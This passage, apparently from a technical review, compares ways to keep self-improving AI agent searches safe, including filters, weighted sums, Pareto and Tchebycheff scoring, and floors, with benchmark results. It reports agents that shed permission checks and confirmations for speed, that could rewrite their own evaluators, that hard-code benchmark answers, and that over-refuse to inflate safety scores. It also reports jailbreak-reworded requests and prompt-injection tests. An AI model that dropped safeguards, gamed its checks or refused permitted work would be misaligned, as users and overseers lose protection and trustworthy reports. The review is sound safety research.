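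The choice of tasks also favours constraints. In the Dafny tasks, an agent that alters the program earns no credit, so forbidding alterations removes only worthless answers. Banerjee and colleagues also prove that some agent within the constraints does at least as well as any single unconstrained model. The proof assumes, among other things, that for any input, every output that meets the specification earns more reward than every output that breaks it. Replacing a forbidden output with the fallback's then always raises the score, so the proof in effect assumes that there is no alignment tax. This is plausible when the violation is cheating that the reward can detect, but less so when an agent works faster by skipping a permission check. The experiments are good evidence that a hard constraint can prevent detectable cheating without lowering the score, and can even raise it.

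### Proved and tested constraints

A proof shows that a constraint holds for every input the specification covers, while testing shows this only for the inputs tried. Most safety filters in self-improvement searches have only been tested, and such a filter can fail even if its measurements are correct.

Moser and colleagues give an example in which the agent doesn't cheat. Suppose an agent can solve all ten tasks, but too slowly for the test's time limit, so its test score is 0. An edit makes it solve one task quickly and give up on another. The test score rises to 1, while the number of tasks it can solve without the time limit falls to 9. After five such edits, both numbers are 5, so the agent has lost half its ability even though every edit passed a gate that required an improvement. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit. A safety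 test that ends after ten minutes has a similar limitation, because it can't detect anything the agent does later.

A stricter gate still relies on the same information. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) found that cautious acceptance reduced the number of regressions but did not make the evaluation of candidates more accurate. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) instead recommends better evidence, including confirmation on data the search has not used.

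A designer can also prove individual results without proving anything about the agent. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), an agent that writes mathematical proofs can change its own workflow and tools. A theorem counts as solved only when the proof checker Lean accepts the proof, and the agent can't edit the part of the system where Lean runs.

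*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a safety rule in code that an agent can rewrite is never hard, because some sequence of edits removes it. Moving the rule into the evaluator doesn't help if the agent can rewrite the evaluator. Only something the agent can't modify, such as external software, hardware or an institution, can guarantee the rule. *Ouroboros* (2026) describes a coding agent that rewrites itself under a written constitution. Five of the constitution's principles are protected from deletion, and an emergency stop must always halt every process immediately. By the first paper's argument, neither protection is hard unless something outside the agent's reach enforces it.

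### What a specification can express

A designer can write a safety property as a specification for SEVerA only if a program can decide from the input and output whether the property holds. Many rules about actions qualify, such as requiring the agent to verify a customer's identity before showing a booking, to write files only in one folder, or not to change the tests. A rule about the order of actions also works if the checker has access to the log of earlier tool calls. Limits on cost or on the number of model calls would also suit this approach, although SEVerA doesn't support them yet.

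Prohibitions are easier to specify than duties because the fallback must also satisfy the rule. A fallback that does nothing satisfies a rule against deleting a user's files, but it breaks a rule to warn the user whenever two drugs interact dangerously. To follow the second rule, the fallback has to recognise the interaction, which is the hard part of the job.

Honesty mostly can't be written as a constraint on inputs and outputs, because it depends on what the speaker believes, which neither contains. A designer could require true statements instead, but the checker would then need the answer to every question users ask. The requirement would also reject honest mistakes and allow an agent to mislead people with carefully chosen facts.

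Some parts of honesty are easier to check. If an agent has to report its actions in a fixed format, a checker can compare a claim that all tests passed with the log of test runs. This would catch invented tool use, provided the agent can't edit the log. The agent could still truthfully report its one successful run and leave out nine failures, unless the format requires it to list every run. For honesty in open conversation, the designer has to fall back on a tested constraint, such as a minimum score on a set of questions.

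### When no candidate passes

The most practical objection to a filter is that it gives the search no direction when every candidate fails. Deb (1998), in *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms*, deals with this by ranking the failures too. His method compares candidates in pairs according to three rules:

- A feasible candidate beats an infeasible one.
- Between two feasible candidates, the one with the better objective value wins.
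- Between two infeasible candidates, the one with the smaller violation wins.

With a safety threshold of 80, these rules rank the four invented candidates B, A, C, D. If the search had found only C and D, it would favour C, which falls short of the threshold by less. Unlike the penalty on the shortfall, the rules need no coefficient, because they never add task points to safety points. They can also save money, because a self-improvement search could run the safety tests first and skip the expensive task evaluation for candidates that fail. Deb similarly points out that a designer wouldn't normally work out the cost of a design that can't be used.

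Deb tested the rules on a problem where only about 0.7% of the search space was feasible. All 50 runs found a feasible solution, while 11 of 50 runs of an earlier method with a penalty coefficient of 1 found none. He also showed that an ordinary penalty is hard to set, using the design of a welded beam. With a coefficient of 1, 13 of 50 runs had no feasible design after about 40,000 evaluations. With larger coefficients, every run found one, but most of the designs were more than 50% worse than the optimum.

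In *A Generic Framework for Constrained Optimization Using Genetic Algorithms*, Venkatraman and Yen (2005) go further and ignore the objective until the search finds a feasible candidate. The risk for agents is that the early search then selects for safety alone, and the easiest way for an agent to be safe is to do very little. Runarsson and Yao's stochastic ranking reduces this risk by sometimes ignoring the constraints, so that a capable but infeasible candidate can survive. All three methods come from problems where each evaluation takes little compute, so they may help less in a self-improvement search.

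A rising threshold is another way to keep task performance relevant to selection. The designer starts with a threshold that some current candidates can pass and raises it in steps. With a threshold of 60, the filter selects C from the four candidates, and the search can build on C's strengths before the threshold reaches 80. The drawback is that early generations descend from agents that would fail the final test.

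None of these methods is suitable if running an unsafe candidate is itself harmful. The methods that Kim and colleagues review for such problems often start from a candidate already known to be safe. One of them discards a new candidate without evaluating it if the most similar earlier candidate was unsafe. The similarity of two pieces of agent code is hard to judge, but a safe starting point is often available, such as an agent with very few permissions. *SafeEvolve* avoids the problem of an infeasible start by requiring each candidate to be at least as safe as its parent, although this is only reassuring if the first parent was safe enough.

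### Arbitrary thresholds and narrow misses

Another objection is that the threshold is arbitrary. Moving it changes which of the four candidates wins, and the scores don't determine where it should be. Weights have the same problem, but a threshold is easier to debate when it refers to something concrete, such as at most one unauthorised refund per thousand requests. It can also come from outside the search, for example from a law or from the record of the system that the agent will replace. A proved constraint needs no threshold, because it holds for every valid input. The objection does hold when the safety score is an average over many unrelated tests, because a threshold of 80 then has no clear meaning.

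The filter also treats a narrow miss the same as a large one, which is easy to fix during the search. Deb's rules rank C above D because C misses by less, and SEVerA reports to the model exactly which conditions it broke. *HarnessEvolve* returns a rejected edit to the editor with a written reason, and abandons the edit only after a fixed number of failed revisions.

If the threshold is 80, a score of 79 still fails at deployment, just as a score of 20 does. That is correct for some rules, since an agent that leaks one customer's records is unacceptable even if another agent leaks a thousand. It is harder to defend for an average benchmark score, because the difference between 79 and 80 may be noise and the filter gives no credit for safety above the threshold. A designer can run more tests on candidates that score close to the threshold before deciding. This takes more resources but keeps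 the rule that no task score can make up for a safety failure.

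## The case for separate objectives and for mixed designs

With a weighted objective or a filter, the designer settles the trade-off before the search starts by choosing a weight or a threshold. A search with separate objectives instead keeps every candidate on the Pareto frontier found so far, and the designer picks one at the end.

The search compares candidates by dominance. One candidate dominates another if it does at least as well on both scores and better on at least one. None of A, B, C and D dominates another, so the search keeps all four. A new candidate with a task score of 50 and a safety score of 80 would drop out, because B beats it on both. One with 60 and 90 would replace B. Dominance depends only on the order of the scores within each objective, so the designer doesn't have to decide how many task points a safety point is worth, or even put the two scores on comparable scales.

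### Mapping the trade-off first

The main advantage of separate objectives is that the designer sees the trade-offs before choosing an agent. Someone who sets a safety threshold of 80 in advance gets B and may never learn that a threshold of 70 would have given them C, with 25 more task points. The frontier shows every step, including the one from D to C, which gains 50 safety points and loses 10 task points. Almost anyone would take that step, but whether to go from C to B or from B to A depends on what the agent will be used for. One search can also provide agents for several uses. A company might run C on public documents and A on customer records, whereas a search with a single weight would have to be run again for the second job.

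Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *MOAE* for postponing the choice on similar grounds, since a fixed weighting can discard a candidate that would have suited another deployment. Their system works on a smaller scale than a self-improvement search, evolving a short set of instructions for planning and tool use while the agent works on a single request. It scores each attempt on task performance, safety and the quality of the steps taken. The first of its seven attempts uses default instructions, and the other six come in two rounds, with one attempt per objective in each round. The system applies a constraint only at the end, when it discards attempts that were worse than the first on task performance or safety. It then ranks the rest by quality of steps, with safety and task performance as tie-breakers. If nothing passes, it returns the first attempt. On TravelPlanner, a trip-planning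 benchmark, this method beat a weighted-sum search with the same number of attempts on task performance and quality of steps.

A Pareto search also has drawbacks. It divides a limited budget among several trade-offs, so a run of 80 agents spread evenly over five trade-offs has 16 for each. It also keeps extreme candidates as possible parents, including D, which is barely safe, and any agent that is safe because it does almost nothing. Jiang and colleagues limit the second problem with a tolerance. When the system selects a parent to make safer, it considers only candidates whose task scores are within a set distance of the best. With a tolerance of 40 points, it would choose B rather than A from the four candidates, because A's task score is 50 points below D's.

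### Several weightings side by side

Harmony Harness, the system for evolving secure coding agents, follows MOEA/D in using several weightings. MOEA/D is an evolutionary method that splits a Pareto search into simpler parallel searches. Each search has its own pair of weights, and the pairs are evenly spaced from favoring one objective to favoring the other. The best harness found so far for each pair is that search's incumbent.

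Yu and colleagues rank harnesses with the Tchebycheff score:

score = max( w_task × (best task − task), w_safety × (best safety − safety) )

"Best task" and "best safety" are the highest task and safety scores that any harness has reached so far, usually in two different harnesses. Together they form the ideal point. A candidate's score is the larger of its two weighted shortfalls from that point, and lower is better. For the four invented candidates, the ideal point is (90, 98), which combines D's task score with A's safety score.

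| Candidate | Shortfall (task, safety) | Score at equal weights | Score at 0.35 task, 0.65 safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (40, 98) | 50, 0 | 25.0 | 17.5 |
| B (55, 85) | 35, 13 | 17.5 | **12.25** |
| C (80, 70) | 10, 28 | **14.0** | 18.2 |
| D (90, 20) | 0, 78 | 39.0 | 50.7 |

The score counts only the larger shortfall, so a candidate gets no credit for doing very well on one objective while it lags on the other. With equal weights, the score selects C. When the safety weight is between about 0.56 and 0.79, it selects B, which no weighted sum can select.

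A new candidate can change how the score ranks existing ones, because it can move the ideal point. At a safety weight of 0.6, B wins because its score of 14 is lower than C's 16.8. Suppose the search then finds a very unsafe agent, with a task score of 100 and a safety score of 10. This agent cannot win, but it raises the best task score to 100. B's score rises to 18 while C's stays at 16.8, so C now wins, even though it is less safe than B and the weights have not changed. A designer can avoid this by fixing the ideal point in advance.

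A harness produced in one search can replace the incumbents of searches with neighbouring weightings if it scores better there. Suppose three searches have safety weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, with C, C and A as their incumbents. The middle search edits C and produces B. At equal weights B is worse than C, so the middle search keeps C. At a safety weight of 0.75, B scores 9.75 and A scores 12.5, and lower is better, so B replaces A. Yu and colleagues let a new harness replace at most two incumbents, which stops a single good result from taking over every search.

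The weights also affect the edits. Before each edit, a model diagnoses the incumbent's failures in either functionality or security, depending on the weights. The model receives the diagnoses from the other searches in that generation and has to choose a different cause, because otherwise the searches tend to produce near-copies of the same edit.

None of this guarantees a minimum level of safety. The deployment rule picks the harness whose worse score is highest. Of the four candidates, it would pick C, which scores only 70 on safety.

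### The comparison on SecRepoBench

Yu and colleagues directly compared acceptance rules within a self-improvement search, which few studies have done. They used SecRepoBench, a benchmark in which an agent fills in missing code in a real C or C++ project. Unit tests check whether the code works, and a known exploit checks whether it is secure. The search started from the same harness and had the same token budget under every rule. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

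| Acceptance rule | Functional | Secure | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No evolution | 66.7 | 56.7 | 46.7 |
| Functionality only | 73.3 | 60.0 | 56.7 |
| Security only | 70.0 | 66.7 | 46.7 |
| Hard constraint | 70.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Weighted sum | 70.0 | 73.3 | 70.0 |
| One objective per generation, alternating | 70.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
| Tchebycheff (Harmony Harness) | 76.7 | 93.3 | 76.7 |

The ranking favours separate objectives, but the margins are small. Each of the 30 tasks is worth 3.3 points. Tchebycheff leads the weighted sum by two tasks, and the weighted sum leads the hard constraint by three. If the 30 tasks are a sample of all such tasks, a score of 70% has a standard error of about 8 points. Using the same tasks for every rule cancels some of that error, and averaging three runs removes some of the agents' considerable randomness. *DarwinX* (2026), which also evolves harnesses,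 notes that repeated runs of one agent on the same tasks diverge even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make a model's output as predictable as possible.

Most of the 20-point lead in security comes from code that doesn't work. Under both the weighted sum and Tchebycheff, the share of functional solutions equals the share that were both functional and secure, so every working solution was also secure. The remaining secure solutions, which failed their unit tests, make up 3.3% of tasks under the weighted sum and 16.6% under Tchebycheff. Blocking an exploit in broken code may still indicate a better security routine, but it doesn't directly help a user.

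The competing rules were also baselines in a paper about Harmony Harness, so the researchers had more reason to tune their own method. They tried weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for the weighted sum but report only one row for all three. The more important omission is the hard constraint's threshold, because a filter's result depends heavily on it. The final agent's security was 60.0%, barely above the starting harness's 56.7%. If that agent passed the filter, the threshold can't have been much higher than 60%, so the experiment tested a lenient filter and can't show how a threshold of 75% or 80% would have done.

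The scoring rule also matters less than other parts of the system. A plain Tchebycheff search reached 63.3% on the joint measure. Confining each edit to one kind of component, such as tools or control logic, raised this to 66.7%, and also letting the agent plan a separate workflow for each task raised it to 76.7%. Together, these two features added 13.4 points, twice the gap between Tchebycheff and the weighted sum when both had them. Yu and colleagues say the scoring rule alone doesn't explain their lead.

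The benchmark also offered little trade-off between the objectives. In a separate run with five weightings, the first two generations had only two harnesses on the frontier, and in the third a single harness was best on both objectives. Agents that did better on one objective tended to do better on the other. Tchebycheff scoring can reach points like B that a weighted sum misses, but this benchmark had hardly any. Yu and colleagues attribute the advantage of Tchebycheff scoring to steady pressure on whichever objective lags further behind, and say the most important next step is to test it where the objectives conflict.

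### Results on unfamiliar tasks

The results above cover only the tasks used to evolve the harnesses. Yu and colleagues also tested finished harnesses on 30 tasks with types of crash that did not appear in the search, but they did not include the harnesses from the hard-constraint and weighted-sum rows. The nearest substitute is a Darwin Gödel Machine run whose single reward combined the two objectives. The table gives each method's gain in security over the starting harness, in percentage points, and the share of unfamiliar tasks with a solution that was both functional and secure. Meta-harness is a search that rewrites the whole harness at once.

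| Method | Security gain, evolved tasks | Security gain, unfamiliar tasks | Both, unfamiliar tasks (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No evolution | – | – | 36.7 |
| Meta-harness, functionality only | +3.3 | −3.4 | 36.7 |
| Meta-harness, security only | +13.3 | +3.3 | 33.3 |
| Meta-harness, both | +16.6 | +3.3 | 43.3 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, combined reward | +20.0 | 0.0 | 33.3 |
| Harmony Harness | +36.6 | +20.0 | 66.7 |

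On unfamiliar SecRepoBench tasks, the Darwin Gödel Machine run lost all of its security gain, while Harmony Harness kept 55% of its own. Harmony Harness led by ten tasks there, which is too large a difference to dismiss as noise. On BaxBench, a benchmark of complete web backends, the Darwin Gödel Machine kept 34% of its gain and Harmony Harness kept 50%.

The comparison is still poor evidence about the scoring rule, because the two systems differ in almost everything else. Some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents had hard-coded details of particular bugs from the tasks used to evolve them. This did not happen in Yu and colleagues' runs, which they credit to a special edit that finds benchmark-specific code and either generalises it or moves it to a separate part of the harness. A weighted-sum search could use the same edit.

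A larger test does show a trade-off. It applied the harness evolved on BaxBench to 357 tasks in five programming languages from a third benchmark, CWEval. Compared with the same model in an ordinary coding harness, the share of secure solutions rose from 73.9% to 89.4%, and the share of functional ones fell from 91.9% to 89.9%. Gaining 15.5 points of security for a loss of two points of functionality is a good trade, but the test did not compare the acceptance rule with any other.

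### A target or a direction

Yu and colleagues say the hard constraint did poorly because it doesn't reward further safety improvements once candidates pass. Tchebycheff scoring, by contrast, keeps rewarding improvement on whichever objective has the larger weighted shortfall.

This explanation fits the security figure of 60.0%, but functionality should also have benefited, because a search that no longer has to improve security can select entirely for functionality. The filtered search reached only 70.0% on functionality, the same as the weighted sum and one task below the search that ignored security. A difference of one task is too small to refute the explanation, but it suggests that something else held the filtered search back, perhaps how it handled rejected candidates, which the paper doesn't describe.

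A filter could also push the search toward greater safety if its threshold rose, for example by 5 points whenever half the archive passed it. But the threshold would need a final value, at which it would become a target again. Without one, it could rise to 90, where only A would remain of the four candidates and the search would have given up another 15 task points for more safety than anyone required.

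That is fine if the threshold stands for a real requirement, but it is a flaw if the score is only a rough indication of safety, as it is in this experiment. The score here is the share of 30 known exploits that failed, and it would be strange to call blocking 60% of them "safe enough" and stop there.

### Pareto search in AgentBreeder

The best-known Pareto search over agents for both capability and safety is an older one, *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025). It evolves scaffolds, the paper's term for harnesses that coordinate several calls to a language model, such as a debate between agents with different roles. The search starts from seven hand-designed scaffolds and adds ten per generation. A separate model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes each new scaffold in Python by changing one parent or combining two.

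The search groups scaffolds by the similarity of their names and code, then finds a Pareto frontier within each group and draws parents from all the frontiers. Each scaffold is therefore compared only with others of similar design, so an unusual one can still be chosen as a parent even if a scaffold in another group does better on both scores.

AgentBreeder has three modes. Blue mode maximises capability and safety. Red mode maximises capability and minimises safety, to find out how a designer with a badly chosen objective might produce a dangerous agent. Capable mode ignores safety. The capability score comes from one of three benchmarks: DROP (reading comprehension), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) or GPQA (graduate-level science questions). For the safety score, a model judges the scaffold's answers to harmful requests from another benchmark, whose makers had reworded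 the requests to get past a model's refusals.

Rosser and Foerster ran blue mode for 20 generations on each capability benchmark and report an average safety gain of 79.4%. The gain is relative to the safest of the seven starting scaffolds, which scored 40.8. The best scaffolds from the three runs averaged 73.2.

| Run | Task score (best starting scaffold) | Safety (best starting scaffold) | Helpfulness |
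| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP | 62.0 (78.0) | 86.0 (40.8) | 83.6 |
| MMLU | 84.0 (81.6) | 84.4 (40.8) | 76.0 |
| GPQA | 36.8 (32.4) | 49.2 (40.8) | 86.8 |

Safety more than doubled in the first two runs but rose by only about a fifth in the third. The DROP scaffold scored lower on the task than six of the seven starting scaffolds, which contradicts the paper's claim that capability stayed the same or improved. Another scaffold from that run scored 79.0 on the task but only 46.4 on safety. On MMLU, task and safety scores both rose, but helpfulness fell to 76.0, from at least 85.2 for every starting scaffold. The GPQA run also produced a scaffold with a safety score of 95.2, which Rosser and Foerster excluded because it got that score by refusing to answer.

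The size of the uplift depends on the baseline. In the tests for capable mode, one of the starting scaffolds scored 55.6 on the same safety benchmark, and the average uplift over that score would be about 32%. Scaffolds from an earlier search that selected only for capability scored between 57.0 and 76.4 on that benchmark. The area under the Pareto frontier, a common measure of a frontier's overall quality, grew by only 12% to 13% in the three blue runs.

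The selection rule may not account for all of the gain either. In blue mode, the instructions for changing a scaffold included safety measures, such as adding an agent for ethical oversight or returning a default answer when something looks harmful. Capable mode left these out. The gain therefore combines the effects of selecting safer scaffolds and asking for them, which the experiment doesn't separate.

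Red mode is cleaner in this respect because nobody asked the editing model for unsafe scaffolds. After ten generations, the least safe scaffold gave unsafe answers to 81.6% of the harmful requests. Its DROP score of 67.7 was ordinary, so a normal task score is little evidence of how safe an agent is. But the least safe starting scaffold was already at 76.8%, and the confidence intervals overlap, so selection had at most a small effect.

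### Floors first, then ranking

A designer can combine the approaches by setting a floor on safety and ranking the candidates that pass by more than their task scores. With a floor of 80, a plain filter always picks B from the four candidates. A mixed design could instead rank A and B by the weighted sum, picking B at safety weights up to about 0.54 and A above that. A's extra safety now counts, but C and D stay excluded whatever their task scores.

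*SafeEvolve* uses this structure. Its gate, which compares each candidate with its parent, works in two stages. First come the floors. The gate rejects a candidate if it:

- lets through attacks that the parent resisted;
- uses tools to help with harmful requests more often than the parent;
- makes many more invalid tool calls;
- loses a lot of ordinary usefulness, with or without an attack under way.

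The floors on safety are strict, while the floor on usefulness allows small losses. Candidates that pass every floor get a soft score, which rewards overall performance, resistance to attacks and success on harmless tasks, and penalises faults such as looping or asking the user unnecessary questions. A candidate can replace its parent only if it also raises the average reward by a set margin.

That reward contains a weighted sum of its own. For a harmless task with a malicious instruction hidden in the data, it is

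reward = 0.25 × usefulness + 0.5 × safety + 0.25 × usefulness × safety

If both scores are either 0 or 1, an agent that resists the attack but fails the task gets 0.5, one that does the task but falls for the attack gets 0.25, and one that succeeds at both gets 1. The last term adds 0.25 only when the agent succeeds at both on the same task. Under an ordinary weighted sum, an agent could get the same average by being safe on some tasks and useful on others.

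Ten rounds of evolution with a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, whose parameters stayed fixed, produced five accepted updates and expanded the library of safety procedures from 26 entries to 47. The evolved library cut the rate of successful attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of hidden instructions, from 2.37% to 0.92%, and raised the share of ordinary tasks completed from 59.8% to 65.0%. On AgentHarm, which tests harmful requests, the harm score fell from 56.5 to 16.8, but the score on harmless requests also fell, from 83.1 to 77.5, and some agents became cautious enough to stop before finishing a job. These results show that a floor followed by a ranking can work, but not that it works better than a weighted sum or a plain filter, because *SafeEvolve* doesn't compare them.

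*Evolution Under Fire* puts the floor on usefulness instead and compares the harnesses that meet it by Pareto dominance. A harness below the floor can't become a parent, but the editor still receives it as an example of what to avoid. Without such a floor, a search for security could favour a defence like CaMeL, an existing system that let through none of 560 attacks in the paper's tests but also completed none of 60 ordinary tasks.

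Its method of choosing parents also deals with noisy scores. For each objective, the search draws a plausible success rate from a distribution that reflects how many tests the harness has taken:

rate ~ Beta(successes + 1, failures + 1)

A harness that passed 18 of 30 tests might get a rate of 0.52 in one draw and 0.68 in the next. The search computes the frontier from these drawn rates and picks a parent from it, so a harness that got lucky in its tests doesn't stay on the frontier in every draw, and an unlucky one gets another chance. With GPT-4o-mini, the harness that the paper highlights reduced successful attacks on the AgentDyn benchmark from 50.4% to 3.0%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed rose from 45.0% to 46.7%. On a second benchmark with a weaker model, successful attacks fell from 82.6% to 62.0%, but helpfulness also fell, from 54.8% to 48.3%.

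A floor relative to the parent covers only the changes that go through the gate. In one experiment, *SafeEvolve* kept updating the procedures while training the model's parameters. The gate still checked every new procedure, but the results were less safe than when *SafeEvolve* evolved the library first and left it unchanged during training. The harm score was 27.0 instead of 12.3 for Qwen3.5-4B, and 41.0 instead of 15.5 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had scored 35.0 before any training or evolution. The gate compares two harnesses on the same model, so it can't reject a change in the model itself. *SafeEvolve* recommends adding floors for the worst case and a strict budget for regressions, and keeping the evaluators where the search can't rewrite them.

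## What safety costs an open-ended search

A safety requirement can lower the task performance a search reaches in two ways. The first is the alignment tax, such as the 35 task points between D and B in the four-candidate example. The second doesn't show up in a table of finished candidates. If the search doesn't edit an unsafe version, it never builds that version's descendants, some of which might have been safe and better at the task than B.

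Most measurements cover only the alignment tax. *SAHOO* (2026), a framework for keeping recursive self-improvement aligned, divides the quality an agent has gained by the alignment drift it has accumulated. Two searches can have the same ratio even if one ruled out a much better line of agents in an early round. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites a finding that alignment training lowers a model's reasoning accuracy by 7% to 31%. Among searches that change only the harness, AgentBreeder and Harmony Harness each lost task performance on at least one benchmark, while SEVerA solved more tasks with its constraints than without them.

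### Stepping stones

Open-ended searches keep mediocre versions because some of them lead to good ones. Zhang and colleagues call these versions stepping stones. The best agent in the DGM's SWE-bench run had two among its ancestors, at iterations 4 and 56, each of which scored lower than its parent. Later edits along the same line produced an agent better than all its predecessors. A search that kept only improvements would have dropped the line at iteration 4.

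The Polyglot results also favour keeping weak versions. The DGM scored 38.0% on a 50-task subset of the benchmark. A variant that always edited the highest scorer reached 30.0%, and one that edited only the latest working version stayed at the starting agent's 14.0%. Three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so these gaps are probably not just noise.

Suppose the version at iteration 4 had been unsafe as well as weak, perhaps because its edit gave the agent a more flexible file tool but dropped the limit on which files it could change. The DGM would have admitted this version because it could still edit code. A safety filter on admission would have rejected it, and the best agent would never have existed in that form. The search might have found another route, since the DGM often tries several implementations of the same feature. But the risk that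 the filter rejects some version in a line grows with the line's length. If each version has an independent 10% chance of failing the safety test, all ten versions pass in only about 35% of ten-version lines.

Rejecting unsafe versions hurts the search only if those versions can lead to safe ones. An agent with a better file tool and a missing limit is a plausible stepping stone, because a later edit can restore the limit and keep the tool. An agent that is fast because it never asks for permission is less promising. Its descendants must either stay unsafe or lose the speed, so rejecting it does little harm to the search. We can't tell from the DGM run which kind is more common, because nobody measured the safety of its versions.

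### Safeguards that cost time

Leaving unsafe versions in the search can also do harm, because later versions may inherit their flaws. A safeguard that asks for confirmation uses up a step, and one that refuses a request may leave a task unfinished. If the fitness score counts only completed tasks, an edit that removes either safeguard can raise the score. The search is then more likely to choose that version as a parent, and its descendants will lack the safeguard too. This can happen even if the edit was meant only to make the agent faster.

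Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, argue that a guardrail inside code the agent can rewrite becomes another thing to optimise. They also describe a "capability ratchet", in which a dangerous tool stays in the library across generations because it is useful. Their experiments mostly concern attacks, and in one framework all 40 malicious payloads persisted through the agent's self-modification. This is good evidence that harmful changes last, but weaker evidence that ordinary selection produces them.

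*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most detailed evidence outside controlled loops designed to test whether burdensome safeguards disappear. It let a personal assistant rewrite its instructions, memory procedures or tools after ordinary tasks, with feedback on whether it had completed each task but none on safety. The study then froze the assistant and compared it with an unchanged copy on new tasks that could all be completed safely. The evolved assistant completed 47.2% of them and the unchanged copy 35.7%.

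The evolved assistant also failed the safety criteria in 43.9% of the 720 tests, while the copy never did. Those figures exaggerate the difference, because the researchers' pipeline searched for tasks that only the evolved assistant would fail. All 3,435 task versions that the pipeline tried give a fairer comparison, although the pipeline was still searching for failures. The evolved assistant failed 1,105 of them (32%) and the copy failed 833 (24%).

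Many of the failures fit the argument about safeguards that hinder the task. Some updates treated a user's wish for speed or completeness as standing permission to skip confirmation. One rewritten tool removed sensitive details only if the caller asked, instead of by default. Changes to tools and skills led to failures most often, in 55.8% of the tests on them. But Das and colleagues did not select among competing candidates, so their results mainly show what happens when feedback covers only the task.

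Two other studies show that safety can decline while an agent improves itself, but they also don't separate the effect of selection from the effect of what the agent learns. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that safety declined even when agents learned only from harmless experience, in experiments of up to 800 steps. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that the unsafe completion rate of SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen, rose from 39.5% to 55.3%.

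### Making task performance the constraint

A designer can also reverse the two roles, as *Evolution Under Fire* does, and put the floor on task performance. Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026), in *PRECEPT*, do this for coding agents. The model and the agent's code stay fixed, and the search edits a library of secure coding principles that the agent consults before writing code. It solves this problem:

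maximise the share of attempts that produce working and secure code, subject to: the share that produce working code ≥ the unmodified agent's share − 3 percentage points

The objective counts only working code because a program that rejects every input would pass the security tests. This problem arose in a preliminary run, where a model-written library led the agent to reject valid input.

If the unmodified agent had a task score of 82 in the four-candidate example, the floor would be 79. C and D would be eligible, and the search would select C, the safer of the two. The designer decides in advance how much performance the search may give up for safety, but doesn't know how safe the result will be. A safety filter instead fixes the level of safety without limiting the loss in performance.

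Guo and colleagues always compare a candidate with the unmodified agent, not with its parent. A gate that compares only with the parent, as SafeEvolve's does, lets small losses in usefulness add up. Guo and colleagues' three main runs accepted 14 to 17 libraries each. If each of 16 revisions could lose three points relative to the one before, the total loss could reach 48 points.

The gate rejects a library for breaching the floor only when the evidence is clear, so a library can fall somewhat below the floor and still pass. With a standard error of two points, the measured loss has to exceed about 6.3 points for the gate to reject it. On held-out tasks, though, none of the three agents lost any performance. The table gives the percentage of attempts before and after the search.

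| Agent | Working code | Working and secure code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | 51.3 → 51.4 | 41.7 → 50.6 |
| Claude Code | 46.3 → 49.8 | 36.9 → 48.5 |
| Qwen Code | 45.0 → 48.9 | 36.9 → 47.8 |

All three agents used the same open model, so this is one result repeated across three harnesses rather than three independent ones. It is also unclear how much the floor contributed. In a shorter run, Guo and colleagues removed the whole acceptance criterion, including the floor, and the agent still produced working code in 48.1% of attempts, compared with 47.4% under the full method. Security differed more clearly, with the share of working code that was secure falling from 96.4% to 90.0% without the criterion.

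Average performance can also stay above a floor while performance on one kind of task falls. One learned principle was to fill in templates with a particular Python function, which misread templates that used double braces. When Codex consulted this principle, its attempts failed their functional tests 72% of the time, compared with 33% for other attempts. On a second benchmark, the learned library reduced the share of working code by more than three percentage points overall, with the largest losses in languages missing from its training tasks.

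On feature requests in real repositories, the search had almost no effect. Codex wrote working, secure code in 6.9% of attempts both with and without a learned library. About half of the failures that Guo and colleagues examined required knowledge of how that project enforced security, which general principles couldn't supply. A floor on performance prevents a large alignment tax, but it doesn't ensure that the search improves safety.

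### The price of permission checks

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, published in October 2026, tests selection for efficiency more directly. A language model repeatedly edits a small program that must have permission before it acts. The program returns data to a logged-in user, writes files inside an allowed folder, uses a tool within the limits of an approval, or acts with a user's consent. Each permission check uses far more resources than the action itself, so the editor can make the program more efficient by reusing an earlier answer. A separate log records every unauthorised action. The program must also complete permitted work to count as correct, so it can't pass by refusing everything.

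The main study followed 288 matched starting points for 12 generations, with three editing models and several selection rules. Every run began with a correct program, called the founder. Under the ordinary rule, the search ran half the tests for the first three generations and all of them after that. The table compares the ordinary rule with stricter ones.

| Rule | Fully correct at the end, of 288 | Average saving in service costs |
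| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary testing, edit the current version | 193 | 60.9% |
| Ordinary testing, always edit the founder | 269 | 47.9% |
| Restore an earlier version that passes | 288 | 43.5% |
| All tests from the start | 288 | 43.4% |

Testing everything from the start seems to reduce savings by 17.5 points. Much of that reduction isn't a real alignment tax, because the 60.9% includes savings that programs made by skipping a necessary check or leaving out permitted work. In the consent tasks, the ordinary rule had saved 70.6% by generation 3, when only 15.3% of its programs were safe.

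These savings also exclude the cost of testing. If each selected version handles only one batch of work, the tests cost more than the agent saves. At 100 batches per version, the total cost with full testing, including the tests themselves, is about 63% of the founder's. Strict testing is therefore easiest to justify for agents that do a lot of work between revisions.

The consent tasks support the argument that a search for efficiency removes safeguards. Lines of programs went from safe to unsafe 61 times, and 60 of those changes coincided with a drop in cost. But pressure to reduce cost isn't the only cause. When the instructions were to write clearer code instead of lowering cost, 30 of 72 consent lines still ended with an unsafe program, compared with 48 when the instructions were to improve efficiency. In a smaller follow-up, Qwen3 Coder's failures persisted even when it was instructed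 not to optimise for cost and cost played no part in the ranking.

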